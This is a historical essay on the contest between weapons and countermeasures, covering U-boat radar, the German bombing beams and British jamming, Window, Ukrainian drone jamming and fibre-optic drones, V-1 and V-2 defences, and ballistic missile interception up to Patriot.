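The Allies could also use the packs' radio messages without reading them. High-frequency direction finders on shore and on escort ships measured the direction a signal came from. An escort could then race along that bearing and force the U-boat to dive before the rest of the pack arrived. German commanders did not know that ships could carry such equipment.

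Aircraft found surfaced U-boats by radar, at first on a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. From June 1942 some aircraft also carried a powerful searchlight, which they switched on for the last part of a night attack. Later that summer the Germans began fitting U-boats with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's pulses and gave the boat time to dive.

A U-boat with such a receiver could detect an aircraft's radar well before the radar detected the U-boat. The strength of the pulse reaching the U-boat falls with the square of the distance, but the echo has to travel back as well, so its strength at the aircraft falls with the fourth power. When the distance doubles, the U-boat receives a quarter of the power it did before, and the aircraft receives a sixteenth.

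The Allies responded with radar on a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect. It relied on the cavity magnetron, which British physicists had developed in 1940 to produce powerful short waves. The shorter wavelength also gave a narrower beam from an aerial of the same size, so the radar could pick out a small conning tower more easily.

British escorts first carried 10-centimetre radar in 1941, but not every ship got it quickly. When a U-boat pack attacked SC 107 in November 1942, the convoy's mostly Canadian escorts were practically blind at night, according to Lloyd and colleagues, because they lacked working radar that could detect surfaced U-boats. Patrol aircraft began using 10-centimetre radar in numbers early in 1943. The Germans recovered a set from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam that February, but U-boats had no suitable warning receiver until the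 autumn.

### March and May 1943

In the first twenty days of March 1943, U-boats sank more than half a million tons of shipping, and nearly two-thirds of the ships they sank were in convoy. Stephen Roskill, the official historian, wrote that the Admiralty had considered abandoning convoys. Lloyd and colleagues found no contemporary evidence of this, and it does not appear in the minutes of the Cabinet committee on the U-boat war, so the story may have arisen afterwards.

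That month the Allies suspended the Arctic convoys to Russia and reduced the escorts for North Africa. According to *Numbers are Essential*, this freed enough ships for six support groups, which could go to any convoy in danger without leaving another unprotected. Two more squadrons of very-long-range aircraft joined the single squadron that had been trying to cover the air gap.

In May 1943 the Allies sank 42 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. *Numbers are Essential* credits Allied reinforcements for this sudden victory, while Lloyd and colleagues stress years of gradual improvement in escorts, weapons, sensors and training. The reinforcements probably explain why the victory came that spring, but they would have achieved much less in 1941, before most crews had the radar, direction finders and training to fight a U-boat pack.

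The Allies took about two and a half years from late 1940 to counter the wolf packs, far longer than either navy had taken to adopt convoys. The U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoys in September 1943 with a new acoustic torpedo to use against the escorts.

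## Radio beams, jamming and decoys, 1940–1944 and in Ukraine

Countermeasures to radio and radar often came faster than those to the wolf packs. British jammers were ready about two months after an RAF aircraft found the first German bombing beam, and in 1943 German night fighters began recovering within weeks from a British device that had swamped their radar. A similar contest over small drones has been under way in Ukraine since 2022, but the largest change, from radio control to optical fibre, took more than two years to have a major effect.

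### How two beams marked a target

The beams were based on a landing aid for airliners. In the early 1930s the German company Lorenz built a transmitter that sent out two narrow, overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. Where the beams overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. If he drifted to one side, he heard only dots or only dashes and knew which way to turn.

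For bombing, another German company, Telefunken, built a much larger version called Knickebein, with an aerial 315 feet across that turned on a circular railway track. The pilot flew along the steady-note lane from one transmitter and dropped his bombs when he crossed the lane from another. German bombers needed no new equipment, because their ordinary landing receivers picked up the signals.

A lane with an angular width of θ radians is about *d*θ wide at a distance *d* from the transmitter. The historian Alfred Price, speaking at a seminar published in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), gives Knickebein's lane as 0.3 degrees wide, or 0.0052 radians. That makes it about half a mile wide at 100 miles, one mile at 200 and 1.3 miles at 250. Two lanes of width *w* that cross at right angles enclose a square with sides of *w*. At a smaller angle φ, they enclose a diamond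 with sides of *w*/sin φ, or 2*w* at 30 degrees.

*The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, puts the system's accuracy at roughly a square mile, which is consistent with a target about 200 miles from both transmitters. That was accurate enough for a bomber to hit a city in the dark or through cloud, but not to hit a factory reliably.

### Finding and jamming Knickebein

The British learned of the beams from several pieces of evidence. In the spring of 1940 they found a note on a captured German airman which, as HistoryNet quotes it, mentioned a "Radio Beacon Knickebein" and a bearing of 315 degrees. An ordinary beacon transmits in all directions and has no bearing, so R. V. Jones, a young physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, suspected a beam. Collier adds that a diary from the wreckage of another bomber also mentioned Knickebein. A German message of 5 June, reproduced in Today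 I Found Out's *Battle of the Beams*, linked Knickebein and Kleve in Germany to a point in Nottinghamshire. In mid-June, prisoners who had kept quiet until then partly confirmed the idea.

A leading expert on radio waves said that such short waves could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. German engineers had also expected a short range, until their tests showed that the beams carried about 30 per cent farther than they had calculated. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, one sceptic at a meeting with Churchill asked why the Germans would need a beam when British pilots managed with ordinary navigation.

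Churchill insisted on a search. On the night of 21 June an Anson took off from Wyton and found the steady note after about twenty miles. The crew traced the lane back towards western Germany and forward over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. They found it was less than half a mile wide. At about 250 miles from the transmitter, that is little more than a tenth of a degree, so the lane was much narrower than Price's figure suggests.

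A new RAF unit, No. 80 Wing, was ready to start jamming in August. Its first jammers transmitted at about 150 watts and were modified from hospital diathermy sets, which used radio waves to heat a patient's tissues. A purpose-built 500-watt jammer, Aspirin, followed. It sent extra dashes, so that a pilot in the steady-note lane would still hear dashes and keep turning.

The jamming was too weak to do this well. Knickebein also transmitted at 500 watts, but its huge aerial concentrated the power in a narrow beam, while Aspirin's spread in all directions. German airmen told Price they could usually hear the beam through the jamming. Most crews stopped following the beams over England anyway, because the jamming showed that the British had discovered the beams, and the crews feared night fighters would be waiting along them. The RAF did try sending night fighters to wait there, but they caught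 nobody.

Other British accounts describe the jamming differently. Fighter Command's wartime despatch in The Gazette praised No. 80 Wing for interfering so subtly that the Germans hardly knew they were being led astray, and *The Blitz* describes transmitters that rebroadcast the signals to "bend" the beam. Price denies that anyone bent a beam on purpose. His witnesses were recalling events decades later, but prisoners had told the British much the same at the time. Aspirin probably worked because the German crews noticed it. By November 1940, German pilots thoroughly distrusted Knickebein, although experienced crews could ignore the interference.

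### X-Gerät, Coventry and Y-Gerät

The Germans already had a more precise system, X-Gerät, which needed special receivers and training. Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it. The pilot followed one beam to the target and crossed three others on the way. A clock timed the flight between the last two cross-beams, which gave the plane's speed over the ground. The device used this speed to calculate when the plane would reach the release point, then dropped the bombs automatically.

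British codebreakers read orders that set the beams to within five seconds of arc, which is less than 13 feet at 100 miles. The figure frightened British intelligence, but it measured only how finely the Germans could point the beams, and the bombing was never nearly so accurate.

The first British jammers against X-Gerät, called Bromide, had just entered service when Kampfgruppe 100 led the raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940. They probably transmitted on the right frequency, but they carried a tone of 1,500 hertz, as Knickebein did, while X-Gerät used 2,000 hertz, so filters in the German receivers could separate the two. The British found the mistake when they examined a receiver from a Heinkel that had crash-landed on the Dorset coast eight days before the raid, and they quickly corrected the jammers.

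No later raid by Kampfgruppe 100 did such concentrated damage, and British intelligence credited the corrected jamming tone. Price believed this too until he met the unit's veterans, none of whom remembered the jamming. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the Germans had expected interference, so they switched on false beams early for the British to jam and turned on the real ones a few minutes before the bombers arrived. Price found only four cases of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports, the first from December 1940.

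The wrong tone therefore mattered less at Coventry than is usually claimed. A full moon lit the city, its anti-aircraft defences were weak and many of its old buildings had timber frames. Airmen in the bombers that followed thought they could have found it without help. But the jamming did hamper the Germans. According to *The Blitz*, switching the beams on late made X-Gerät less efficient.

Knowing where the beams pointed also helped the British place decoys. By the summer of 1940, a department under Colonel J. Turner had built about seventy dummy airfields, which drew 36 attacks in June. That autumn, Turner's decoys were drawing about 5 per cent of the German bombing effort. The department later lit decoy fires, known as Starfish, to attract bombers looking for a burning city, and by January 1941 its crews were lighting them along the bombers' expected line of approach.

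In Y-Gerät, the third German system, a ground station sent a signal to the bomber, which transmitted it back. The delay gave the bomber's distance, and a controller on the ground told the crew when to drop their bombs. British engineers began spoofing the system in February 1941, almost as soon as the Germans had come to rely on it. In an operation called Domino, they also sent the signal back, using the BBC's idle television transmitter at Alexandra Palace in London. An extra delay of 10 millionths of a second would have moved the bomber's apparent position by about a mile.

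Teletronic's *History of the BBC* says the operators kept the power low for the first few nights so that the Germans would blame their own equipment. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The "Bernhard/Bernhardine" System*, controllers managed to order bomb release in only a fifth of Y-Gerät raids in the first half of March. Germany moved most of its bombers east soon afterwards, so neither side learned how the contest would have continued.

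### Window over Hamburg

By 1943 the British were the ones bombing at night, and the Germans were using radar to defend against them. On the night of 24 July, 791 British bombers set out for Hamburg, each dropping one bundle of metallised paper strips, code-named Window, every minute.

A conducting strip reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long, because the wave then drives a large current back and forth along it. The German Würzburg radars, which directed guns, searchlights and fighters, worked at around 500 megahertz, a wavelength of about 60 centimetres, so the strips were 30 centimetres long. About 2,000 strips gave the same echo as a heavy bomber. Price calculated that the whole force would have looked like 11,000 aircraft, which is about right if each bundle stayed visible to radar for a quarter of an hour.

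Searchlights swung about aimlessly and controllers on the ground could not direct their fighters. The RAF lost 12 bombers, or 1.5 per cent. At the 4.7 per cent loss rate of the previous months' attacks on the Ruhr, it would have lost 37. In the next two big raids on Hamburg, each by 700 to 800 aircraft, it lost 17 and 27.

### Why Britain waited

Britain could have used Window more than a year earlier. The Chiefs of Staff approved it in April 1942 but withdrew permission when Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would also confuse the radar in British night fighters. The Germans also held back their own version, Düppel.

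By October 1942 British intelligence was certain that the Germans understood the principle of Window, so secrecy was no longer a good reason for delay. Fear of retaliation lasted longer, and Fighter Command dropped its objections only when it had evidence that an improved airborne radar could pick out a bomber among the strips. In April 1943 an Air Ministry conference heard that factories had made too few strips and cut them to the wrong size, but it still recommended introducing Window on 1 May. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed it again until after the invasion of Sicily. At a meeting on 15 July the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, still feared for British cities, and Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision to use Window.

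Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that using Window from April to mid-July 1943 would have saved about 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. Delaying its use was defensible in the spring of 1942, when German aircraft were bombing Exeter, Bath and York and the RAF had no radar that could cope with the strips. A year later Germany had few bombers left in the west, so the delay is much harder to justify.

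Portal's estimate was probably too high. The Air Staff had assumed that German guns and fighters using radar would hit nothing once Window was in use, and that the strips would therefore prevent about a third of the losses. But from the first Hamburg raid to mid-November, the RAF lost 4.1 per cent of the bombers it sent to Germany, only slightly less than over the Ruhr. Many of the later targets were deeper inside Germany, so losses might have risen without Window. The Germans had also started to recover within weeks.

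### The German recovery

Before Hamburg, a German controller usually guided one fighter at a time towards one bomber, using the radars that Window swamped. A month before the Hamburg raids, Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed a method that needed no radar guidance. In "Wild Boar", as Weapons and Warfare describes it, single-engined day fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers against the light of searchlights, flares and burning streets. In "Tame Boar", controllers directed fighters into the bomber stream on its way to or from the target, and the crews then searched for bombers themselves. Window helped the Germans do this, because the long cloud of strips showed roughly where the stream was. Radar operators also learned to tell the bombers from the strips, which only drifted with the wind.

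On 17 August, less than four weeks after the first Hamburg raid, the Germans shot down 40 of the about 600 bombers (nearly 7 per cent) that attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde under a bright moon. Jack Furner, a wartime navigator speaking at the same seminar as Price, put British losses during the attacks on Berlin from November 1943 to March 1944 at about 600 aircraft in 10,000 sorties, or 6 per cent. By then the night defences were inflicting heavier losses than before Window.

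New equipment contributed to this. Asher (2015), in *On Flexibility*, a review of a book by the Israeli officer Meir Finkel, mentions guns that fired upwards into a bomber's unprotected belly. Asher also mentions receivers that picked up transmissions from the Pathfinders, the aircraft that led the British stream and marked the target. The strips could not hide these transmissions because they only masked radar echoes.

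The Germans also fitted their night fighters with a new radar, SN-2, over the winter. It worked at about 90 megahertz, a wavelength of 3.3 metres, so the 30-centimetre strips hardly affected it. The radar was only one of the causes of the heavy losses that followed. In the worst raid, on Nuremberg at the end of March 1944, the British lost 94 bombers, according to the History Learning Site, which says the German pilots attacked by sight, helped by moonlight and the bombers' vapour trails.

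The British had no good counter to SN-2 until they captured a set by chance. On 13 July 1944 the crew of a Ju 88 night fighter got lost and landed at Woodbridge, in Suffolk. Their aircraft carried an SN-2 and a receiver called Flensburg, which homed on Monica, the small radar that warned British bombers of fighters behind them. British specialists flew the Ju 88 in trials and found that Monica had been guiding German pilots to the bombers. The RAF removed Monica from its bombers and, within about two weeks of the landing, began dropping longer strips that worked against SN-2.

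### Drones in Ukraine

A small drone is easy to jam near its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance from the transmitter. Suppose the operator and the jammer transmit at the same power in all directions. A drone 5 kilometres from its operator and 100 metres from the jammer is 50 times closer to the jammer, so it receives a jamming signal 2,500 times as strong as its instructions. Aspirin had no such advantage over Knickebein, which transmitted from a huge aerial.

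A Ukrainian officer named Shutyi, whose account appears in Euromaidan Press, met almost no jamming near Donetsk in late 2022. One of his unit's Mavics, which are Chinese-made commercial quadcopters, survived for six months. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, in the south, and had trouble with three Mavics within two weeks. Because the unit had moved, it is hard to tell how quickly jamming spread along the front, but jamming could clearly end a drone's useful life in days.

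A jammer blocks only the frequencies it covers, so drone makers can respond by moving the control link to another band. This works until the other side jams that band too. Some drones also carry a camera and software that lock on to a target the operator has chosen and steer the drone without a radio link over the last stretch, where jamming is strongest.

A drone guided by optical fibre needs no radio link. It unwinds a very thin cable as it flies, which carries the operator's commands and the video. Both sides tried such drones at first without large effect. Jamming had blunted much of Russia's drone force until the spring of 2025, when, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, Russia's Rubicon drone group used fibre-optic drones in the Kursk region to damage or destroy hundreds of Ukrainian trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks.

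Ukrainian soldiers told Euromaidan Press in *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) that other drones could cut the fibre by flying across it, and that most systems they used had added a radio link as a backup. In September 2025, the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian specialist's report that Russia was finishing tests of a fibre-optic version of its Molniya drone, but that the cable reduced its range and warhead size. Jammers were still useful months after Kursk. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv found that the Russians there still mostly flew radio-controlled drones because they lacked operators trained to fly fibre-optic ones.

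Defenders have had to detect fibre-optic drones and then stop them physically. The Atlantic Council lists shotguns, barriers, acoustic sensors and radar tripwires among the methods, some improvised and others needing much longer to develop. None has been as effective against fibre-optic drones as jamming was against radio-controlled ones.

A company that controls a communications service can also cut a link at once. SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite internet for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, judged that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on distant supply routes but would probably not stop attacks nearer the front. Russia had been developing other links since late 2025, including mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another.

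### Why the steps were short

The table gives the time from a weapon's first effective use to the first clear sign that a counter was working. Defenders sometimes remained vulnerable after that.

| Method | Effective use | Counter | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | Night offensive, September 1940 | Jamming, ready in August 1940 | None |
| X-Gerät | Coventry, November 1940 | Effective jamming, December 1940, but rarely afterwards | 1 month |
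| Window | Hamburg, July 1943 | New fighter tactics, August 1943 | Under 4 weeks |
| SN-2 radar | Winter of 1943–44 | Longer strips, July 1944 | 6 months or more |
| Fibre-optic drones | Kursk, spring 2025 | Barriers, guns and sensors | No general counter by early 2026 |

Most of the fast counters were small changes to existing equipment. Engineers could change a jammer's tone without building a new transmitter, and a factory could cut strips to a new length. Tests were also quick. One flight confirmed that the Knickebein beams existed, and trials with a single captured aircraft showed that German fighters could home on Monica. Producing a new radar or training operators for a new kind of drone took months.

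Equipment changes faster when its users and makers work closely together. In Ukraine, GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers who work alongside the troops and constantly adjust drones with private developers. Russia seems to adapt more slowly, but it mass-produces changes that have proved effective. A Ukrainian workshop may therefore develop a countermeasure first, while Russia supplies its own to more units.

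Users also learn quickly whether equipment works: a crew knows the same night whether its radar worked, and a drone operator sees the picture disappear. The cause of a failure can be much harder to establish. British intelligence's explanation for Kampfgruppe 100's poor results after Coventry was plausible but largely wrong, because bad weather, dark nights and the unit's small size could have the same effect as jamming.

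## The V-1 flying bomb, the V-2 rocket and missile defence

In 1944 Germany began attacking London with two new long-range weapons within three months of each other. The first, the V-1 flying bomb, was a small pilotless aircraft. Within about eleven weeks, the British were destroying most of the V-1s that reached their defences. The V-2 rocket was a ballistic missile, which burns its fuel in the first part of its flight and then coasts and falls to its target. The British found no way to shoot it down, and they could not jam it because instruments inside the rocket usually controlled its flight. Defenders did not stop ballistic missiles convincingly in battle until 2003, and then only short-range ones.

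### A target that could not dodge

The V-1 had a simple jet engine and a warhead of about a ton (Collier, *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of his official history). An automatic pilot used a compass to keep it on course, and another device brought it down after a set distance. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences during the V-1 attacks, wrote in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) that it left its ramp at about 200 miles an hour, crossed the English coast at 340 and reached London at about 400.

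The V-1 was hard to hit even though it flew straight, because it flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. That was too high for light guns to hit reliably and too low for the mobile heavy guns, which their crews turned by hand. A target at height *h* and speed *v* passes overhead at an angular speed of *v*/*h*. At 340 miles an hour and 2,500 feet, that is about 11 degrees a second, compared with 4 degrees at the 7,000 feet that the Air Ministry had once predicted. Hill's dispatch in The London Gazette (1948) records that he had warned of this gap between the light and heavy guns before the attacks began.

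Only the fastest fighters could catch a V-1. Mechanics stripped off the fighters' armour and paint and polished the surfaces, which helped make some of them up to 30 miles an hour faster. A pilot patrolling over land usually had about five minutes to attack a bomb before it reached the guns. If he fired from closer than 200 yards, the warhead could destroy his own aircraft. In the first six weeks, such explosions killed six airmen. Instead of firing, some pilots slid a wing under the bomb's wing and tipped it over.

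### The plan and the first attacks

The British had been preparing since 1943. That autumn, intelligence convinced most officials that a pilotless aircraft was coming, and in early December Hill was ordered to plan a defence. His plan, ready by March 1944, put fighters in front, then a belt of guns on the North Downs (the hills south of London), then balloons trailing steel cables. The gunners' radar sets were to stand in hollows, where they would be harder for the Germans to jam.

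Allied bombers had wrecked most of the original launching sites by the end of April. The Germans replaced them with simpler, better-hidden sites that could launch far more bombs than Hill's plan allowed for.

The Germans planned to open the attack with about 500 bombs on the night of 12–13 June, but most of the sites had never fired a trial shot and lacked safety equipment. Collier says in *The Flying Bomb*, another chapter of his history, that they launched ten. Four reached England, and one killed six people in Bethnal Green. Hill thought the attack too small to justify moving the guns, and the Chiefs of Staff agreed.

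The Germans tried again on the night of 15 June and launched 244 bombs at London by noon the next day. Of these, 73 reached Greater London. The defences brought down 33, but 11 of those fell inside the built-up area, where they could still kill people. Hill then ordered the planned deployment. His staff had expected it to take 18 days, but almost all the guns and balloons were in place within five.

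About a hundred bombs a day came over, and for most of the next month about half of those that crossed the coast still reached London. The guns destroyed fewer than a tenth of the bombs observed. Fighters did better, but they and the guns interfered with each other. A pilot chasing a bomb could enter the gun belt without realising it, and gunners sometimes fired on him.

### Moving the guns to the coast

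On 10 July Hill decided to keep fighters out of the gun belt altogether. He asked Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler, who was on his staff, to explain the change to the pilots. While writing the explanation, Ambler concluded that the guns should be on the coast. Allied bombing had removed most of the danger of jamming, so the radar sets no longer had to be placed in hollows to shield them. On the coast the radar would have a clear view, and most of the flying bombs that the guns hit would fall into the sea.

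Ambler presented this to Hill on the morning of 13 July. That afternoon Hill met General Pile, who commanded the guns, and ordered the move before the meeting ended. About 23,000 men and women moved with their equipment, and the heavy guns were ready at dawn on 17 July. The Air Staff told Hill that he should have consulted them and would be responsible for the result.

The move at first looked like a mistake. In the first six days after it, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within range, about 43 per cent, reached London. That proportion was the same as before, because the share destroyed by fighters fell as much as the share destroyed by guns and balloons rose. The guns then improved quickly. Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* gives the share of engaged bombs destroyed by the guns as 10 per cent before the move and 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60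 and 74 per cent in the weeks after it.

Pile later wrote that his own staff had thought of moving to the coast. Duncan Sandys, the minister who chaired the committee on German long-range weapons, said that he and Pile had pressed a reluctant Hill to do it. Alexander found no record of either man proposing it to Hill, but he found that a technical committee had discussed on 20 June how useful the coast would be for a new type of fuze. The main argument for the move was therefore available more than three weeks before Hill acted on it.

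### Radar, predictor and fuze

The guns improved because several new devices arrived together, each of which dealt with a different source of error.

The American SCR-584 radar followed the bomb automatically and continuously measured its bearing, height and distance. Its narrow beam traced a small circle around the direction the dish pointed, and if the echo was stronger on one side of the circle, motors turned the dish that way.

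A predictor, which was an electrical computer, used these figures to work out where the gun should aim. The difficulty is that the aiming point depends on how long the shell takes to arrive, which in turn depends on the aiming point. If the bomb is at position **p** with velocity **v**, the predictor has to find a point **q** such that

**q** = **p** + **v***t*(**q**)

where *t*(**q**) is the shell's time of flight to that point. A V-1 at 340 miles an hour flew about 2,500 feet in five seconds. The calculation assumes that the target keeps to its course while the shell is in the air. A bomber pilot could turn, but the V-1 could not.

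The guns then had to turn fast enough to follow the predictor. Electric motors drove the heavier static version of the 3.7-inch gun, but it normally needed a concrete base. Army engineers designed a portable steel platform for it, and 379 static guns were in position by mid-August.

The last source of error was the timing of the burst. The crew had to set an ordinary time fuze before firing, and a shell travelling at 2,000 feet a second goes 200 feet too far if the fuze is a tenth of a second late. The proximity fuze avoided this with a tiny radio in the shell's nose that sent out waves and picked up their reflection from the target. Because the shell and the target were getting closer, the reflection came back at a slightly higher frequency, and the two signals combined into a pulsing one that grew stronger as the distance shrank. When this signal was strong enough, it set off the shell.

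British analysts estimated that the proximity fuze was about seven times as lethal against V-1s as the fuze it replaced. Gunners could not use it freely until the guns moved to the coast, because inland a shell that missed might burst near the ground. By August the static guns needed 100 to 150 rounds for each bomb destroyed, compared with 600 with the older radars and fuzes.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because crews were also gaining experience and no longer had to hold their fire for fighters. Collier gives the most credit to the move, which seems reasonable because the fuze depended on it and the radar worked better at the new sites.

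### When the V-1 window closed

The table uses Alexander's figures for the bombs that the defences observed. The leakage figures include many bombs that missed London anyway.

| Period | Bombs observed | Destroyed by fighters | Destroyed by guns | Destroyed by balloons | Leakage | Reached London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June – 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 924 | 261 | 55 | 58% | 43% |
| 15 July – 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 847 | 1,198 | 176 | 41% | 28% |
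| 16 September 1944 – 14 January 1945 | 638 | 71 | 331 | 0 | 37% | 10% |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 4 | 87 | 0 | 27% | 10% |

On 28 August the defences destroyed 90 of the 97 bombs that approached, and four reached London. Allied troops were about to overrun the launching sites in northern France, which fired their last bomb on 1 September. The defenders had therefore countered the bomb shortly before the army would have stopped the launches. This took about eleven weeks from the first bombs, or almost nine months from Hill's orders in December 1943. The longer figure better reflects the work involved, because the gunners could not have moved so quickly without the plans, telephone lines and trained observers they already had.

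The Germans partly countered the guns by launching V-1s around them, from bombers over the North Sea. Hill and Pile extended the gun belt up the east coast, but on 24 December about fifty aircraft launched bombs at Manchester from farther north. Thirty of the bombs crossed the coast, and the defences destroyed none of them. Only one fell in Manchester itself, but the raid killed 37 people. Hill thought more attacks from unexpected directions would have had some success, but the Germans did not repeat the attempt, and the air-launching unit stopped operating three weeks later.

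### Why nothing could engage the V-2

The first V-2 to reach Britain fell on Chiswick, in west London, on the evening of 8 September 1944 and killed three people. In a test in October 1942, a V-2 had reached a height of more than fifty miles and a speed of about 3,300 miles an hour, almost ten times that of a V-1 at the English coast. A V-2 took less than five minutes to fly from Holland to London.

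No fighter could come close to the V-2's height or speed. A heavy gun was effective up to perhaps five miles, and the rocket fell through those last five miles in about ten seconds or less. A shell took roughly as long to climb that far, so gunners had to fire before the rocket came within range, aiming at a point on its predicted path.

In December 1944, Pile proposed using radar to detect a V-2's launch and guns to put a curtain of shell fragments in its path as it came down. His staff thought that 150 rounds would have a one in fifty chance of success. Collier's chapter *The Long-Range Rocket* says that at a meeting in January the scientist Charles Ellis put the chance at one in a hundred and Watson-Watt at one in a thousand. In March a panel of scientists estimated that 400 rounds might have, at best, a one in thirty chance.

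At these odds, destroying one rocket would have taken 7,500 to 150,000 rounds, compared with 100 to 150 for a V-1. Of the 518 rockets that fell in the London region during the whole campaign, the guns might have stopped about five at odds of one in a hundred, and probably none at one in a thousand. Hill thought the idea contained "the germ of a successful countermeasure" and wanted a trial. The Chiefs of Staff refused on 30 March, three days after the last rocket fell, partly because the firing might alarm the public.

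From January 1945, radar was at least good enough for operators to warn the London Underground of approaching V-2s so that it could close the floodgates in its tunnels under the Thames. Operators gave 228 of these warnings and later classed only eight as false. Only three rockets fell in London without a warning. The government did not extend the warnings to the public, partly because so many of the rockets fell outside London.

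### Launch areas, supplies and false reports

The other way to stop the rockets was to attack them on the ground. This was difficult because a launching site was only a small slab of concrete or a stretch of road, usually in a wood or suburb near The Hague. Dutch resistance workers reported launch locations, and fighters flew about a thousand sorties over the area in the first ten days. From November, fighter-bombers also attacked suspected rocket stores.

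Attacks on the Haagsche Bosch, a wooded park in The Hague, on 21 and 22 February almost stopped launches for more than sixty hours, but launches then resumed at their earlier rate. On 3 March, British medium bombers aiming at the same park allowed wrongly for the wind and hit a crowded district instead. By 7 March, according to a German report, air attacks had damaged 48 rockets and killed 51 men in the rocket units in Holland. The Germans fired more than a thousand rockets at England during the campaign.

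Attacks on railways may have helped more, because the rate of fire seems to have depended mainly on how many rockets and how much fuel reached the launch units. Those attacks were part of the wider war, so their effect on the rockets is hard to isolate.

British intelligence also used the German agents it controlled in Britain to spoil the Germans' aim. During the V-1 attacks, it had them report the locations of bombs that had flown too far with the times of bombs that had fallen short, so that the Germans would shorten the range and more bombs would land before reaching central London. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, objected that this meant choosing which Londoners would die. The agents sent similar reports about the V-2. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that ran them, later wrote that the rockets' average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week between 20 January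 and 17 February 1945.

A successful deception could explain that, but the V-2 was so inaccurate that its average point of impact could also have drifted for other reasons. The share of rockets landing in Greater London had also risen, from a third in December to a half in January.

In his dispatch in The London Gazette, Hill blamed the rocket's poor results on its inaccuracy and on the small scale of the attack, which the Germans had divided between London and Antwerp. He did not claim that the defences had beaten it. He argued that a heavier attack would have been easier to counter, because the Germans would have had to store rockets and fuel near the launching sites, where heavy bombers could destroy them. His argument is plausible because bombing the V-1 depots had reduced launches for a time. But those launches soon recovered, so Hill was perhaps too confident that bombing would have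 brought the rockets back down to their original numbers.

V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain. The attacks ended when the Germans withdrew the launching units, mainly for fear that the Allies would capture them. The Allies had still not found an effective counter to the rocket. In July 1946, British planners concluded that rockets were so hard to intercept that no potential enemy should have bases within 400 miles.

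### Intercontinental missiles

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and distance stopped being a protection. American planners had begun to consider missile defences in 1945, but contractors told them that such defences were beyond the technology of the day, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*. The US Army had begun work on an interceptor called Nike-Zeus in 1956 (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009).

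The Soviet Union was the first to intercept a ballistic missile. On 4 March 1961, an interceptor carrying conventional explosive destroyed the warhead of a medium-range missile over Kazakhstan. On 21 December, an American Nike-Zeus intercepted a smaller American missile travelling at about 3,000 miles an hour, a little slower than the V-2 of 1942. Flight International (1962) guessed from photographs that the Nike-Zeus had missed by 300 feet. The US Army replied that this was well within the lethal radius of the nuclear warhead the interceptor was meant to carry.

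In July 1962 Nike-Zeus intercepted an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The target had set out from California, 4,700 miles away, at 16,000 miles an hour, according to Time's *The Flyswatters*. The U.S. Army's *A Majestic Bullseye* calls this the first interception of such a missile at its true range and speed.

The test proved that an interceptor could meet one missile whose launch its crew expected. In a war, many warheads would arrive together, along with decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Nike-Zeus had radars that could each follow only one object at a time, and the government never approved the system for production.

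Its successors used electronically steered radars that could follow many objects, and two nuclear-armed interceptors, Spartan and Sprint. Spartan was meant to attack warheads in space. The very fast Sprint would intercept any that got through, once the air had slowed the decoys. Spartan first flew against an intercontinental missile on 28 August 1970 (Lang 2014, *SMDC History*).

The system, by then called Safeguard, became fully operational at a single site in North Dakota on 1 October 1975. Its 100 interceptors, the most that a treaty with the Soviet Union allowed, were meant to protect American missile silos. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army shut down most of it early in 1976. Soviet missiles now carried several warheads each, so a few dozen missiles could use up all the interceptors. Nuclear explosions overhead, including those of Safeguard's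 own warheads, could also have blinded its radars.

Nobody has used a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile in war, so there is no first effective use to count from. Counted from the Soviet test of 1957, defenders took five years to make a successful test interception and eighteen to have a working site. Neither was an effective counter, because the Soviet Union could still have destroyed American cities. The United States relied instead on the threat of retaliation, much as Baldwin had expected Britain to do against bombers.

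After 2002 the United States deployed a new system to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Its interceptors have to collide with the target and carry no nuclear warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted six failures in ten interception tests.

### Patriot and short-range missiles

Short-range missiles are slower than long-range ones and spend less time, or none, in space, where decoys work best. In January and February 1991 Iraq fired about 80 modified Scuds, descendants of the V-2, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American Patriot batteries tried to stop many of them. Patriot was originally an anti-aircraft missile, and the version used in 1991 exploded near its target and threw out fragments.

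American officials first claimed almost complete success for Patriot. The Army later reduced its estimate of the success rate to about 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in Israel. In 1992 the GAO reported strong evidence that a warhead had been destroyed or disabled in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Theodore Postol and George Lewis, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied news videos and concluded that Patriot had destroyed few warheads, if any.

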